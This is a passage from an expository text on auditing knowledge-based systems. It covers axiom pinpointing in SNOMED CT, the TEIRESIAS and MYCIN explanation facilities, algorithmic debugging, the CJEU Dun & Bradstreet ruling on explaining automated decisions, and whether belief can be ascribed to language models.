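The simplest method removes one axiom at a time and uses an inference engine to check whether the conclusion still follows. It puts the axiom back only if the conclusion no longer follows. On the small model, removing axiom 1 breaks the conclusion, so axiom 1 goes back. Removing axiom 3 makes no difference, so it stays out. After twelve tests, only axioms 1, 2, 8 and 11 are left. On SNOMED CT, the method needs 379,704 tests and had not finished after 24 hours.

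Repeated halving discards many axioms at once by splitting them into two halves and testing each. If one half entails the conclusion alone, the program discards the other. If neither does, both halves contain something essential, and the program searches each in turn while keeping what it still needs from the other. In the small model, neither axioms 1–6 nor axioms 7–12 are enough alone, so the program keeps 7–12 while it searches 1–6, dropping 4–6 together and then 3. It then keeps 1 and 2 while it searches 7–12, and finds that it needs 8 and 11. For a set of nine axioms in SNOMED CT, this method takes about a hundred tests. For the finger amputation, it took 1,565 seconds (26 minutes) and found six axioms. This set is larger than the model's because SNOMED CT groups its relations and used two of them for location, but the six axioms showed the same misuse of the triplets.

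The third method first collects a *module*, a small part of the knowledge base that contains everything relevant to one concept. It starts with the concept's name and adds any axiom whose left side uses only names it has already reached. The names on the right side then count as reached. An axiom with ≡ can be read in either direction.

The program starts from AmpOfFinger, and axiom 1 leads it to Amp, *site* and FingerStructure. Axiom 11 then leads from FingerStructure to HandPart, and axiom 8 leads from HandPart to HandStructure and EntireHand. The program has now reached Amp, *site* and HandStructure, so axiom 2 qualifies when read from right to left. The hand and upper limb axioms 7, 9, 10 and 12 follow. The program never reaches Inj, EntireFinger or FingerPart, so it leaves out axioms 3 to 6 and has eight axioms to search instead of twelve.

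In SNOMED CT the saving was large. The module for the finger amputation had 57 axioms and took 0.04 seconds to collect, and halving then found the minimal axiom set in about half a second. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn proved that such a module contains every minimal axiom set for every conclusion of the form "every A is a B" about its starting concept. The program could therefore also confirm that this set was the only one, by removing each of its axioms from the module in turn and finding that the conclusion no longer followed.

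They repeated the search for 27,477 conclusions, about 0.5% of the total. The average set had about seven axioms and the largest had 36. With modules this small, removing axioms one at a time took an average of 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for halving.

Short sets of axioms are useful in an audit because people can check them by hand. The search relies on the engine for every test, so if the engine is unsound, the search could return axioms that don't entail the conclusion. If the set has only six axioms, a reader can catch this error.

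Another approach modifies the engine to record which axioms it uses as it reasons. According to Peñaloza's *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*, this adds almost no overhead when one explanation is enough, but the record may contain superfluous axioms, so a program usually has to trim it afterwards. An earlier tool of this kind from Baader's group worked well on a medium-sized medical vocabulary but ran out of memory on SNOMED CT.

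### When one conclusion has many causes

In the SNOMED CT sample, 68% of the conclusions had a single minimal axiom set. The rest had at least two, so an unwanted conclusion will remain if an editor breaks only one of the sets.

The number of minimal axiom sets that produce a conclusion can grow exponentially with the number of axioms. Suppose the axioms lead from one concept to another in ten steps, and each step can go through either of two intermediate concepts. Each route through a step takes two axioms, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 axioms. A derivation uses one route at each step, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal axiom sets. With thirty steps, there are 120 axioms and more than a billion sets. Listing them all is impractical, but an editor who saw the pattern could block the conclusion by removing one axiom from each of the two routes at a single step.

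A complete list would still not show what to repair. Axioms 1, 2, 8 and 11 are all needed to produce the amputation error, and the search cannot rank them. The axioms for injuries have the same form as those for amputations, so someone has to know that a hurt finger means a hurt hand but a lost finger does not mean a lost hand.

The investigator also needs the axioms as the editors wrote them. At one time SNOMED CT's standard distribution left these out and supplied only the finished hierarchy. Outsiders could see that a concept was in the wrong place but could not trace the reason. They could ask for that concept to be moved, but other concepts would still be misplaced because of the same axiom.

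### Amputations in SNOMED CT today

*How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, by Baader, Schulz and colleagues, proposes replacing the triplets with a more expressive logic, in which one can state directly that a part of a part is also part of the whole. An injury would have a "location", which carries over from a part to the whole, so a finger injury would count as a hand injury. An amputation would have an "exact location", which does not carry over, so a finger amputation would not count as a hand amputation. The change would remove two auxiliary concepts for every body part and make classification faster.

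The new version was difficult to make compatible with other parts of SNOMED CT, which use the auxiliary concepts, so it would have to reproduce them. To recover axiom 11 in full, the new version needs a rule that any part of a proper part is itself a proper part. This rule and the rule that every proper part is a part together create a circular dependency that OWL 2, the standard language for such vocabularies, does not allow.

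SNOMED CT still uses the triplets. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a teaching guide based on the editorial rules of January 2026, explains that the sites of disorders and procedures are usually "structure" concepts, because a procedure on the liver need not involve all of it. Part-of relationships exist in the release files but do not affect classification. The guide also describes some irregular uses of the triplets. For example, the tissue around the kidney is a "kidney structure", although it is not part of the kidney, so that an abscess there counts as a renal abscess.

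Finger amputations still come under hand amputations. ART-DECOR's *Amputation of hand*, which uses an undated copy of SNOMED CT, gives the site as "hand structure", as in axiom 2. It lists "partial amputation of hand" among the concepts beneath amputation of hand, and ART-DECOR's *Partial amputation of hand* lists "amputation of finger, except thumb" beneath that. Find-A-Code's *Partial amputation of hand 442558001* dates the intermediate concept to July 2009.

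The arrangement suggests that the editors now mean "amputation of hand" to include the loss of part of a hand. If so, the classification is correct and the name is misleading. If they still mean the loss of the whole hand, the old error remains. The axioms are the same either way, so only a statement from the editors can settle which meaning they intend. "Amputated entire hand", a separate concept for a patient's condition, is better for counting lost hands. Find-A-Code's *Amputated entire hand 1288020005* dates that concept to September 2023.

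The editors have worked to complete the triplets and clarify their names. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2017 International Edition* (2017) reports the addition of 5,427 "entire" concepts. Under SNOMED International's *Naming Convention for SEP Model*, every name for such a concept must contain the word "entire", while plain "liver" may serve as a synonym for "liver structure". Staff still maintain the list that pairs structures with their entire and part concepts, and SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) records that they updated and validated it for that release. The same notes link to a public list of known issues that have not yet been fixed.

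Automatic tests cover other kinds of fault. The *release validation framework*, a program, tests each release against groups of quality assertions. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification* lists further checks that developers should build, for example that every active concept has at least one active axiom and that no active axiom mentions a retired concept. The twelve-axiom model would pass both checks, since its axioms are well formed and up to date. The specification also gives each axiom a permanent identifier and dates each version, so someone tracing an error can find the release in which an axiom changed.

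### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

Axiom pinpointing works only on conclusions the system has drawn. When the fault is a missing sentence, there is no axiom to pinpoint, so the investigator has to work back from what the system should have concluded. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped doctors do this with MYCIN.

In Davis's example, MYCIN has named two bacteria as likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert accepts *E. coli*, rejects *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and says that two others, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas* and displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a rod-shaped bacterium with certain laboratory properties and its category is not known.

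From here TEIRESIAS needs eight questions to find the fault:

| Question | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Is rule 184 correct? | Yes |
| Should its condition have failed for this patient? | Yes |
| Which clause should have been false? | The one requiring that the category is not known |
| Should MYCIN have been able to conclude a category? | Yes |
| Which one? | Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria |
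| Are the two rules that could have concluded this correct? | Yes |
| Should either have applied? | No |
| Is a rule missing? | Yes |

Before the sixth question, TEIRESIAS displays the two rules and marks the clause where each one failed. One rule required that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, which this patient had not. If the expert had replied that one of the rules should have applied, the search could have continued to whatever earlier rule made its failed clause false.

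The expert then types a new rule in English, and TEIRESIAS translates it into code and back into English for approval. Its first translation misreads the word "infection" and includes a clause that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The expert removes this clause, which would have made the new rule fail for this patient.

TEIRESIAS also reports that similar rules usually include a clause on where the organism entered the body. It suggests the digestive tract, and the expert accepts. This suggestion needs more scrutiny than it gets in the dialogue, because TEIRESIAS took the digestive tract from this patient's record, so the clause would fit this case whether or not it belongs in a general rule.

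When MYCIN runs the case again, all three errors are gone. Once the category is established, rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule uses the category to conclude *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. An expert who had treated the three errors separately might have written three rules. TEIRESIAS stores the new rule with its author, its date, the patient and the expert's reason for adding it. Davis mentions that MYCIN's experts were sometimes astonished by an old rule and couldn't see why anyone had written it.

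The example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence of how well it works. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, and chose that rule to demonstrate as many of TEIRESIAS's abilities as possible. The final check covered only one patient. An auditor would also want to rerun earlier cases, in case the new rule makes a previously correct answer wrong.

### Algorithmic debugging

TEIRESIAS relies on an expert to judge general rules, whereas *algorithmic debugging*, which the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982, requires a person to judge only particular results. Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, explain that the debugger repeats the faulty computation and arranges its steps in a tree. The wrong answer is at the top, and beneath each result are the results it depended on. A person marks results as right or wrong until the debugger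 finds a wrong result that depends only on right ones. The piece of program that produced that result must be at fault, because everything it received was correct.

Shapiro's own example is a program for sorting numbers. It takes the first number in a list, splits the others into those that are no larger and those that are larger, sorts each group and joins everything together. Given the list 2, 1, it returns 2, 1. The debugger asks two questions:

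1. Splitting the list containing only 1 around the number 2 put 1 in the "larger" group. Is that right? The programmer answers no.
2. Splitting an empty list around 2 gave two empty groups. Is that right? The programmer answers yes.

The wrong split depended only on the correct one, so the debugger reports the rule that made the wrong split. That rule puts a number in the "larger" group without checking that it is larger, and adding the check repairs the program. The programmer did not have to read any code to answer the debugger's questions.

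Larger programs need more questions, and the order of the questions affects how many are needed. Shapiro's simplest strategy starts at the bottom of the tree and may ask about nearly every step. His *divide-and-query* strategy asks about a result whose answer will eliminate about half of the remaining steps. In a computation of 1,000 steps whose tree divides evenly, it needs about ten questions. *Optimal divide and query* later showed that divide-and-query does not always ask the fewest questions possible and presented a version that does.

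Missing answers are harder for the user, who has to judge whether a whole set of results is complete. In the taxi example, the debugger would show that the search for links out of San Francisco found nothing and ask whether that is right. If the owner says no, it reports that the *Links* relation is incomplete. That report is accurate if the designers never listed the bridge, but misleading if the index is broken. With a broken index, an owner who opens the knowledge base to add the sentence about the bridge will find it already there, and can then suspect the engine.

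In designing TEIRESIAS, Davis also assumed that the inference engine's builders had already debugged it. He provided a last resort for an expert who rejects MYCIN's conclusion but can find no error in the reasoning.

Caballero and colleagues found that algorithmic debugging had spread to many kinds of programming language but had not moved from universities into industry. Recording the tree can make a program much slower and use a lot of memory. Some of the questions are also hard to answer, so several debuggers let the user reply "don't know" and move on to another step.

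## Explaining a conclusion to a user or reviewer

A program needs to explain its right answers as well as its wrong ones, because a doctor who gets a diagnosis from it has to decide whether to act on it, usually before anyone can know whether it is correct. *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter on the infection-diagnosis system MYCIN, cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

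A knowledge-based system can build an explanation from its record of the rules it used. That record shows how the system got from the facts to the conclusion. It usually doesn't show why anyone should believe the rules, or why the system asked its questions in the order it did.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN keeps its record in a "history tree" (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). Each entry is a goal, such as identifying an organism, and lists any question MYCIN asked the doctor, the rules it tried, and the clause that failed in each unsuccessful rule. Because MYCIN works backwards, each fact that a rule still needs becomes a goal one level down.

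When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then searches for the rule that needs the fact and the goal that rule serves. It prints the rule in English, separating the conditions it has already established from those still open. Typing WHY again repeats the search one level up. Typing HOW searches downwards for the rules that established a fact. If the doctor supplied the fact, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

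Clancey gives an example in which the patient, J. Smith, may have meningitis. MYCIN's 23rd question is whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times.

| Fact the doctor asks about | Rule that needs it | Goal the rule serves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient a compromised host? | 343: A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. | Is the patient immunosuppressed? |
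| Is the patient immunosuppressed? | 395: A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. | Has the patient received corticosteroids? |
| Has the patient received corticosteroids? | 543: If the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). | Which organisms are causing the infection? |

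The doctor then answers no to question 23. MYCIN uses rule 343 to conclude that the patient is not immunosuppressed and rule 395 to conclude that the patient has not received steroids, so rule 543 fails at its fourth condition. If the doctor later asks how MYCIN reached the conclusion about steroids, it cites rule 395 and question 23.

That reply is useful because MYCIN never asked about steroids, but inferred from the answer to a broader question that the patient was not taking them. A doctor who answered no while thinking of leukaemia, and forgot that the patient takes steroid tablets, could find the mistake by reading the trace.

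MYCIN generates its English explanations from templates. Its programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and wrote a fill-in-the-blank template for each function, so a new rule needs no explanatory text of its own. MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and reporting what prevented them from applying.

However, the explanation routines rely on their programmers' understanding of how the inference engine works and do not read the engine's code. If someone changes the engine without updating the routines, MYCIN could keep giving clear explanations of a procedure it no longer follows. An auditor should therefore retest the explanations after any change to the engine.

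### What a list of rules leaves out

MYCIN's rules looked like good teaching material, and Clancey built a program called GUIDON to discuss MYCIN's cases with medical students. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a failed exchange in which a student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause of an infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this conclusion.

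The student's answer was reasonable, and MYCIN had a rule connecting ages from 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. But MYCIN had not applied this rule because other conditions in it were still unknown, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that provided the evidence. Another rule, which connects alcoholism with a different bacterium, requires the patient to be over 17. This age condition looks like the first one in a printout, but it is there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, not as evidence.

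Clancey concluded from such failures that the rules lacked three kinds of knowledge, which he called strategy, structure and support. Rule 543, the rule about steroids, lacks all three.

Strategy is the plan that determines what to consider next. In rule 543, it explains the order of the conditions, which narrow the diagnosis from general to specific.

Structure is how concepts are grouped. Steroids belong with alcoholism and a low white blood cell count because all three weaken a patient's defences. The three organisms in the rule's conclusion are all gram-negative rods, a large class of bacteria. MYCIN's rules don't contain these groupings, or the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

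Support is the reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Structure and support together can connect rules that seem unrelated. Another MYCIN rule concludes that a patient with a very low white cell count may have an infection with *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas* (0.5) or *Klebsiella* (0.5). Clancey explains the rule by supplying the steps it omits. A low count is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts get infections from organisms already in the body, including these three. The same steps explain rule 543. A reviewer who saw the two rules side by side might ask why *E. coli* gets 0.75 in one and 0.4 in the other. There may be a good answer, but someone reading several hundred rules in numerical order is unlikely to think of the question.

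### The rule against tetracycline

MYCIN has a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

The missing steps are these:

1. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and stays there.
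2. This permanently blackens the child's teeth.
3. Blackened teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. Doctors should avoid drugs that cause such changes.

None of this appears in the rule, and MYCIN can follow the rule correctly without it. If the doctor asks for an explanation, MYCIN can only print the rule again.

A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can tell when to break it. If the infection might kill the child and no other drug will work, this drug is worth using even though it stains teeth. Knowing the reason also helps with checking the age limit, which Clancey gave as eight in 1983 but as seven in 1993. The two versions of the rule don't show which age is right, but someone who knows the reason can look up the age at which the teeth finish forming.

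Knowing the reason behind a rule also helps when the rule fails because the world has changed. Coccidioides meningitis, a fungal disease that people normally caught by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley, once turned up in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the organisms there. MYCIN's rules could not account for these cases, but Clancey points out that a human expert can, because the disease worked as usual and only the organisms' route to people was different.

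Deciding how much support to supply is hard. The four steps above don't explain how the drug binds to bone, and explaining that would soon require the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests stopping when the explanation reaches something the reader already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth. The right stopping point therefore depends on the reader. A pharmacologist auditing the rule may want chemistry that a medical student would find tedious.

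### Stating the strategy separately

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) describe their rebuilt version of MYCIN, which holds the types of disease in an explicit tree. Its strategy consists of *meta-rules*, which are rules about what to do next that mention no particular disease. For example, when two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how long they last or where in the body they occur, one meta-rule makes the system ask a question that separates them.

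NEOMYCIN keeps its rules for weighing evidence separate from the medical facts, which also removed a good deal of repetition. MYCIN's developers believed that circumstantial evidence should still count, though for less, when there is laboratory evidence as well. They never stated this as a principle but wrote it into 40 pairs of rules, with one rule in each pair for patients with laboratory results and one for patients without. An auditor checking how MYCIN treated circumstantial evidence would have had to read all 80 rules.

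*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows how the level of description affects a system's answer when the user asks WHY. If MYCIN has asked whether a patient lives in a crowded environment, it answers by citing a rule that treats crowding as weak evidence (certainty factor 0.2) for *Neisseria* meningitis. If NEOMYCIN has asked whether a patient has been in hospital recently, it answers that it is rounding out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history, because some general questions remain unasked.

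A doctor can judge from NEOMYCIN's reply whether this is a sensible stage at which to ask about medical history. But the reply doesn't mention any disease, so the doctor doesn't learn what a recent hospital stay would suggest. The best explanations give both the program's strategy and the specific medical reason for the question. In an example from Hasling and colleagues, a program explains that it is asking about medications in general to find out about penicillin, and that it asks general questions before specific ones where it can.

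Separating the strategy took many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules. Later maintainers without access to them would have had to guess what each clause was for.

### Generating a program from its reasons

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) is mainly concerned with support. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high.

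An early version of the program generated explanations by translating its own code into English. When a user asked how it handled calcium, it output that if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. This was accurate, but half of it described record-keeping, and a doctor could not learn from it why calcium matters. The programmer knew why but left the reason out because the program could work without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

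Programmers can instead store a paragraph of explanation beside each piece of code, but someone can edit the code and forget to update the paragraph. If a programmer raised the calcium limit in the code from 10 to 11, the stored text would still give 10.

Swartout's system, XPLAIN, avoids both problems by writing the advice program itself, from a set of medical facts and general principles, and keeping a record of how it did so. For potassium, the steps are as follows:

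1. The goal is to anticipate digitalis poisoning.
2. A general principle applies to this goal. If something about the patient can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug, reduce the dose when it is present.
3. XPLAIN searches its medical facts for anything that fits. It finds that low potassium encourages other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
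4. XPLAIN fills in the principle and writes the instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if potassium is low.

High calcium also fits the principle, so XPLAIN writes a similar instruction for it.

When the finished program requests the patient's potassium level and the doctor asks why, the program finds the step in the record that produced the question. It then gives the goal, the causal facts and the resulting action. If the doctor asks why it requests the calcium level, it gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN also marks record-keeping steps and leaves them out of explanations for doctors.

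The code and the explanation come from the same facts, so the explanation can't stop matching the code, as stored text can. But if someone had entered a false fact about potassium, XPLAIN would have produced both a bad instruction and a fluent medical argument for it. An auditor therefore has to check the facts against medical evidence, which is easier now that they are written down. The sample explanations also justify lowering the dose but not the size of the reduction, which can harm a patient if it is wrong.

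Users are sometimes confused by the wording of a program's questions rather than by its reasoning. In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try the older program and ask him questions as they used it. One of them could not tell whether "renal function stable" covered a patient whose kidneys were abnormal but not changing, which it did. A user who misreads a question can easily enter a wrong fact. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not analyse them statistically.

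### Whether a justification shows that a rule is correct

Clancey found that doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed. When they did offer reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively enough that the reasons clearly weren't steps they normally went through. Some popular reasons are also false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, as a way to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but the rule still works.

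In 1993 Clancey took back his earlier view that support is objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a *design rationale*, a record of why the system's builders chose one version over another. He argued that people can find any number of justifications for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances of its use. He thought a good rationale describes what went wrong when people used the previous version. For a tetracycline rule, it might record that the system had recommended the drug for a six-year-old with a mild infection and that a paediatrician had objected.

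Studies can establish whether tetracycline stains growing teeth, so Clancey's point goes a little too far if it suggests that evidence can't settle anything about a rule. His point is much stronger for the recommendation based on that fact, which depends on how ill the child is and what other drugs are available. A justification is most useful to an auditor as a list of claims to check. An auditor who sees only the tetracycline rule can look up nothing but an age, while the version with its reasons includes claims about bone and teeth and a judgement about what matters more.

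### Explanations that report and explanations that persuade

A faithful trace of a system's reasoning can be a poor explanation for an ordinary user. Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system, while end users often need an account that substantially reorganises the reasoning and adds information. Doctors do something similar for one another. According to Clancey, they tend to reach a diagnosis through loose associations, then check that everything fits by telling a causal story, for example that the bacteria must have entered the blood from the lungs.

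Such a story may be true and helpful. But it doesn't describe how anyone reached the conclusion, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the system will do next time.

Suppose the greenhouse controller opens the vents and prints this explanation: "The air inside was above 30 °C and the air outside was cooler." An auditor can use the log to see whether the controller had these readings at the time and applied a rule with these conditions. A separate proof checker can check whether the rule and the readings entail opening the vents.

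An argument can pass the proof check without being the one the system used. For example, the controller might have a forgotten instruction to open the vents every day at noon. The auditor can look for this by running the case again with the inside temperature at 29 °C. If the vents still open, something other than the stated reason can open them.

Both the temperature rule and the noon instruction may have applied that day, in which case the explanation was true but incomplete. Repeating both runs without the noon instruction would settle this. If the vents then open at 34 °C and stay shut at 29 °C, the temperature rule works as described. Changing facts that the explanation leaves out, such as the day of the week, would also show whether any of them alters the outcome.

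The survey of 200 physicians measured only what doctors wanted, not whether explanations help people catch errors. To test that, researchers could give reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect conclusions, show the rule traces to half of the reviewers, and count how many conclusions of each kind each group accepts. Suppose reviewers without traces accept 75% of the correct conclusions and 40% of the incorrect ones, while reviewers with traces accept 90% and 70%. The traces would have made reviewers more trusting but worse at telling correct conclusions from incorrect ones, because the difference between the two rates would have shrunk from 35 points to 20. A study that reported only the rise from 75% to 90% would make the traces seem helpful.

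### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

European law requires some explanations to describe what actually happened. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU's highest court interpreted in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also indicated that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

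An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed a minimum that the company should disclose, including the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to supply scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The company would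 also have to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to her. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used their data as well as which data it used.

An invented example shows what different explanations would provide. A company scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on age, address and time at that address, then refuses anyone whose average is below 50. One applicant scores 70, 40 and 25, so her average is (70 + 40 + 25) / 3 = 45 and the company refuses her. If she had lived at her address for two years, she would have scored 55 on that factor, and her average would have been (70 + 40 + 55) / 3 = 55.

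| Explanation | What it contains | What the applicant can learn | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Each rule that set a value, then the average and the refusal | Everything that happened, if the trace is short enough to follow | Whether each step follows and matches the log |
| Formula | The average of three values, with refusal below 50 | Very little without her own values | The arithmetic, once the values are available |
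| Plain account | Her short time at the address lowered her score most, and two years there would have changed the result | Which data counted and what would have made a difference | The claim about two years, by running the case again |

"Equal weighting" describes this formula correctly, but it applies equally to an applicant who scores 95, which is why the customer in Vienna learned so little from it. The plain account is closest to what the Court described, but it is also the easiest to make up. A trace of three or four rules might also satisfy the Court, but a trace of several thousand steps would not.

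None of the three contains any support, so the applicant would not learn whether people who have recently moved are less likely to pay their bills. The judgment concerns how a company used someone's data and does not require the company to prove that its factors predict anything.

Companies often object that a full explanation would give away trade secrets. The Court held that a company that makes this objection must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Even if the customer receives only a plain account, the authority can therefore obtain the formula and the values and check whether that account is true.

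## Deciding which levels a learned system has

In every audit described so far, the auditors had sentences to read. The designers of a learned system don't write such sentences, and its behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training program fits to data. Before auditors can check what the system knows or how it reasons, they have to decide whether it can be described as knowing or reasoning at all.

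The best-known learned systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces more text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 1 give 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with every input. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, developers train these models on trillions of tokens to predict each token from the ones before it,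 and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco and Marin County". The training algorithm changes many weights very slightly, and the same weights also help produce text about cookery and tax. The finished file is a list of numbers, and no line in it states the fact. Developers often place written instructions before the user's text. An auditor can read those instructions, but no inference engine guarantees that the output follows from them.

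### A level can be missing

Newell called each level of a computer a specialisation of the level below, so an arbitrary circuit need not have a description as a program. Describing an object only by its mass, by contrast, works for every object. Whether a system has a description at the next level up is therefore an empirical question.

A language model certainly has an implementation level, made up of its weights, its activations and the code that multiplies them. Since that code is an ordinary program, the model also has a symbol level in Newell's sense. But the symbols in the code stand for lists of numbers, not for things like bridges, so an auditor who reads the code can learn what calculations the model performs but not what it has learned about San Francisco. Anyone who claims that the model also has a logical level or a knowledge level would have to show it, and people disagree about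 what evidence would be enough.

### Ascribing knowledge from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that successful prediction was enough to justify describing a system by what it knows. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predict that it will act rationally on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. On this view, a system can have a knowledge level without storing its knowledge as sentences. If we can predict a driverless taxi's route by assuming it knows the bridge is closed, that description is a good one whether the taxi contains a rule, a table or ten billion weights.

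Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems and that rationality played the same part in both accounts. He objected that Dennett made the levels depend on the observer, whereas he held that they "really exist, as much as anything exists". An auditor would do much the same work under either view, since both require predictions that could fail. If the predictions did fail, Dennett would conclude that the intentional stance is not much use for this system, while Newell would conclude that the system may have no knowledge level.

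The stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals or people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which takes a Dennett-style view of belief, points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a model asked to answer as a ferry captain in 1930, seven years before the Golden Gate Bridge opened, might say that no bridge crosses the strait. That answer would be poor evidence of what the model would tell a driver today.

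Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the question into an experiment. In one of their three settings, a model reads a patient's details and answers 16 separate prompts about chronic kidney disease. Three ask how likely the disease is, and 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then look for a single number between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, that accounts for all the answers about that patient. For each decision they use the formula

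log-odds of choosing the test = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the inferred belief

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the model's answers and keep *b* above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to order the test. With invented values of 2.2 for *a* and 2 for *b*, the model orders the test about 10% of the time when its inferred belief is 10%, half the time at 25%, and 90% of the time at 50%. Its threshold for testing is therefore 25%.

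The method worked well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second number to the description did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the whole set, but weaker models did much worse.

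The prompts also worded the same choice in different ways. Testing whenever the chance of disease is above 20% is the right policy if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. It is also right for a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because 4*p* − (1 − *p*) is positive when *p* is above 0.2. Weaker models often acted only on a stronger belief when the prompt called the choice a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

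These results support only a limited knowledge-level description of capable models. A hospital's risk formula that based every decision on one score would pass the same test perfectly, yet few people would say much about its beliefs. The test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model could pass it while being wrong about kidneys. Each case also depends on a single yes-or-no fact, whereas a description of what a taxi knows has to cover thousands of facts and what follows from them.

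Auditors also have to decide whether they are describing a model or a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same patient several times and give a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A finding about one conversation may therefore not hold for another with the same weights and the same patient.

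### The same question in other words

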